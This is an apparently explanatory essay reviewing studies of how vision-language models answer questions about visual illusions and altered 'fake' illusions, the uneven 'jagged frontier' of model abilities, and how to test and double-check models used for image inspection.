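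Bowers and colleagues cite other researchers' example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way. To find out whether two systems share a mechanism, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time and see whether both respond alike. The most useful experiments are "severe" tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant respect. Bowers and colleagues argue that, by this standard, deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychology.

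In a published reply, neuroscientists including Schrimpf objected that the critics offered no better model and avoided the public platforms for comparing models. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with the criticism and also argued that networks' strategies were becoming less like people's as the networks grew larger and more accurate. In the more recent silhouette results, most models were more accurate than people but few made the same errors, which also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to how a model does a task.

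The objection about better models matters more to scientists who want a theory of human vision than to people who only want to know when a model will fail. The advice to change one thing at a time helps people predict failures whether or not the objection is right.

### Illusions that are not there

Visual illusions are useful for such experiments. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small circles looks bigger than the one surrounded by large circles. A model that answers "they are the same size" may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the textbook explanation. Researchers can test this by making one circle larger, since a model that was only repeating the explanation would still say the circles are the same size.

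*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten well-known illusions. Each illusion had a counterpart without the trick, such as lines of obviously different lengths or a duck that looks only like a duck, and nearly all also had a simpler control picture. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the counterparts as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the controls.

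That opening phrase was false for the counterparts and might mislead some people too. Ullman assumed the human score instead of measuring it, and he scored the models' answers by himself. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful version in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, with fixed answer options and 52 human participants. They asked two questions about each picture, one about how it looks and one about what is actually there, and counted the picture as correct only if both answers were right.

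| | Genuine illusions | Fake illusions | Fakes without the surrounding elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 14.3% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 60.7% | 0% | 11.8% |
| People | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |

For the models, the last two columns cover only fakes whose genuine version the model had got right. GPT-4o beat people on the genuine illusions but got only 3 of the 21 matching fakes right. Its usual mistake was to say that one circle looked bigger but the two were actually the same size. The human figures are based on the most common answer to each picture, so they don't show individual mistakes.

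Claude did nearly as badly after the researchers removed the surrounding circles and left two plain circles of different sizes (last column), so recognising the Ebbinghaus figure can't fully explain its errors. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the model to choose the actual features "regardless of how it appears", which hints that appearance and reality differ. That would be the kind of problem with the question that Firestone describes.

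*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* used far more pictures, covering 27 illusions, and altered them so that the correct answer flipped. GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the originals and 4.45% of the altered versions. With the elements that cause the illusion removed, it was right on 96.55% of the originals and 52.24% of the altered versions.

The scores give little support to the researchers' conclusion that GPT-5 relies on memory whereas the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 relies on perception. Haiku scored 45.52% on the original pictures and 50.66% on the altered ones. A model whose answer never changed between the two versions of a picture could be right on only one of them, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. The scores add up to about 96% for GPT-5 and for Haiku, and to less than 100% for all 15 models. So on average, none of the models showed much sign of noticing the change when the illusion's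 elements were present, though some changes were too small for people to notice reliably.

Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered pictures of size illusions by 63.97 points but lowered its score on the originals by 84.30. A model that had simply switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would produce much the same result, although the researchers took the rise as evidence of hidden visual ability.

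### Whether newer models still do it

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The study used new drawings of 25 illusions, each in three versions: the illusion, a reversed form, and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. The models gave 460,800 answers to questions that ranged from giving a false hint to stating the truth.

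Claude 3.5 had failed on plain circles, but this mistake had nearly disappeared. On similar control pictures with a real 10% difference, Sonnet chose the correct side at least 99% of the time, and so did Haiku when it could reason first. Without reasoning, Haiku was correct 77% of the time. Watanabe did not combine a real difference with the misleading elements, as Ullman and Shinozaki's group had, so it is still unknown how these models would do on that harder test.

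Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked what was physically there, but usually gave it when asked how the picture looked, even if the prompt had already stated what was there. Its answers also tended to switch sides when the drawing was reversed, which recognising a famous illusion would not explain. For 16 of the 25 illusions, Sonnet's answers with reasoning on depended on the elements that cause the effect in people.

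But for five figures, the models also reported the illusion in the controls. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, people see a triangle between three notched discs. When the notches faced outward, so that people no longer see a triangle, the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. They also reported movement or shimmering in patterns after Watanabe had removed the feature that produces the effect.

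Newer models still report illusions that aren't there, though in fewer cases. Watanabe tested two models from the same company and no people. The results also can't show whether Sonnet's more human-like answers come from something like human perception or from learning how people describe such drawings.

### The jagged frontier

People often call this uneven pattern of ability the "jagged frontier." The phrase comes from a study of office work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. The paper used it to describe the finding that AI assistance improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem about equally hard. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

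The experiment involved 758 consultants and GPT-4. On tasks within the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Outside the frontier, they gave correct answers 19 percentage points less often. The study measured people using a model, but the phrase "jagged frontier" now often describes the abilities of the model itself.

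People who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones. Someone who can prove a theorem can surely count the mugs on a table, because people learn to see and count long before they learn to write proofs. A model's training doesn't guarantee that order. Written mathematics is plentiful, while image captions rarely give an exact count or describe the outline that several objects form together. This makes it less surprising that the order of difficulty for models on Humanity's First Exam was closer to the reverse of the human order than to a match.

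*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that a high score on one set of questions doesn't prove a model has the broad ability that the same score would suggest in a person. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may build its answers from similar ones. A low score doesn't prove a broad weakness either, since a model that can't find a hidden word may still be excellent at reading charts or at mathematics.

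### Testing models and relying on them

A test of a model used to check images has to include whatever the model is supposed to catch. Suppose a factory checks 1,000 photographs of a part, and ten of the parts have an extra hole. A model that always reports a normal part is right 99% of the time and finds none of the faults. This is a plausible risk, because the models that missed most of the alterations in VLMBias made no mistakes on ordinary pictures. Inspection means looking for departures from what is normal, which is where a model's expectations do the most harm. Real scenes can also mislead, and Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, call cases where appearance departs from physical fact "situational illusions".

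Testers should also check that the answer comes from the image. Researchers have reported a model that ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without access to the X-rays. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six vision-language models conflicting images and text, and many answers copied the text. That is a problem if the task is to check whether a caption or form matches a photograph.

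Xie and Alanwar found the opposite dependence in a robot controller. When only the instruction identified the task, the controller carried out the correct task in 97% of trials. In scenes whose layout had always indicated the task, it followed a changed instruction in 0% of trials. Testing those scenes with their usual instructions would not have revealed that the controller was not using the instructions.

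Safety testers often want to know whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, and Firestone's warning matters most here. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the ability is missing, because the model may succeed with another image size, a different question or a code interpreter. Even a real weakness may not last. Qwen3.5-9B learned to read most hidden text after a small amount of training, so it would be unwise to rely on such text to keep automated systems out.

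Using a second model as a checker has limited value because different models often fail the same question. People are more promising checkers because their errors differ more from the models'. If a person and a model each missed 10% of faults independently, together they would miss only 1%. But people don't reliably correct a model's mistakes when they work with its answers, as the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 show. If the person judged the image before seeing the model's answer, the two judgements would be more independent, although none of these studies tested that arrangement.
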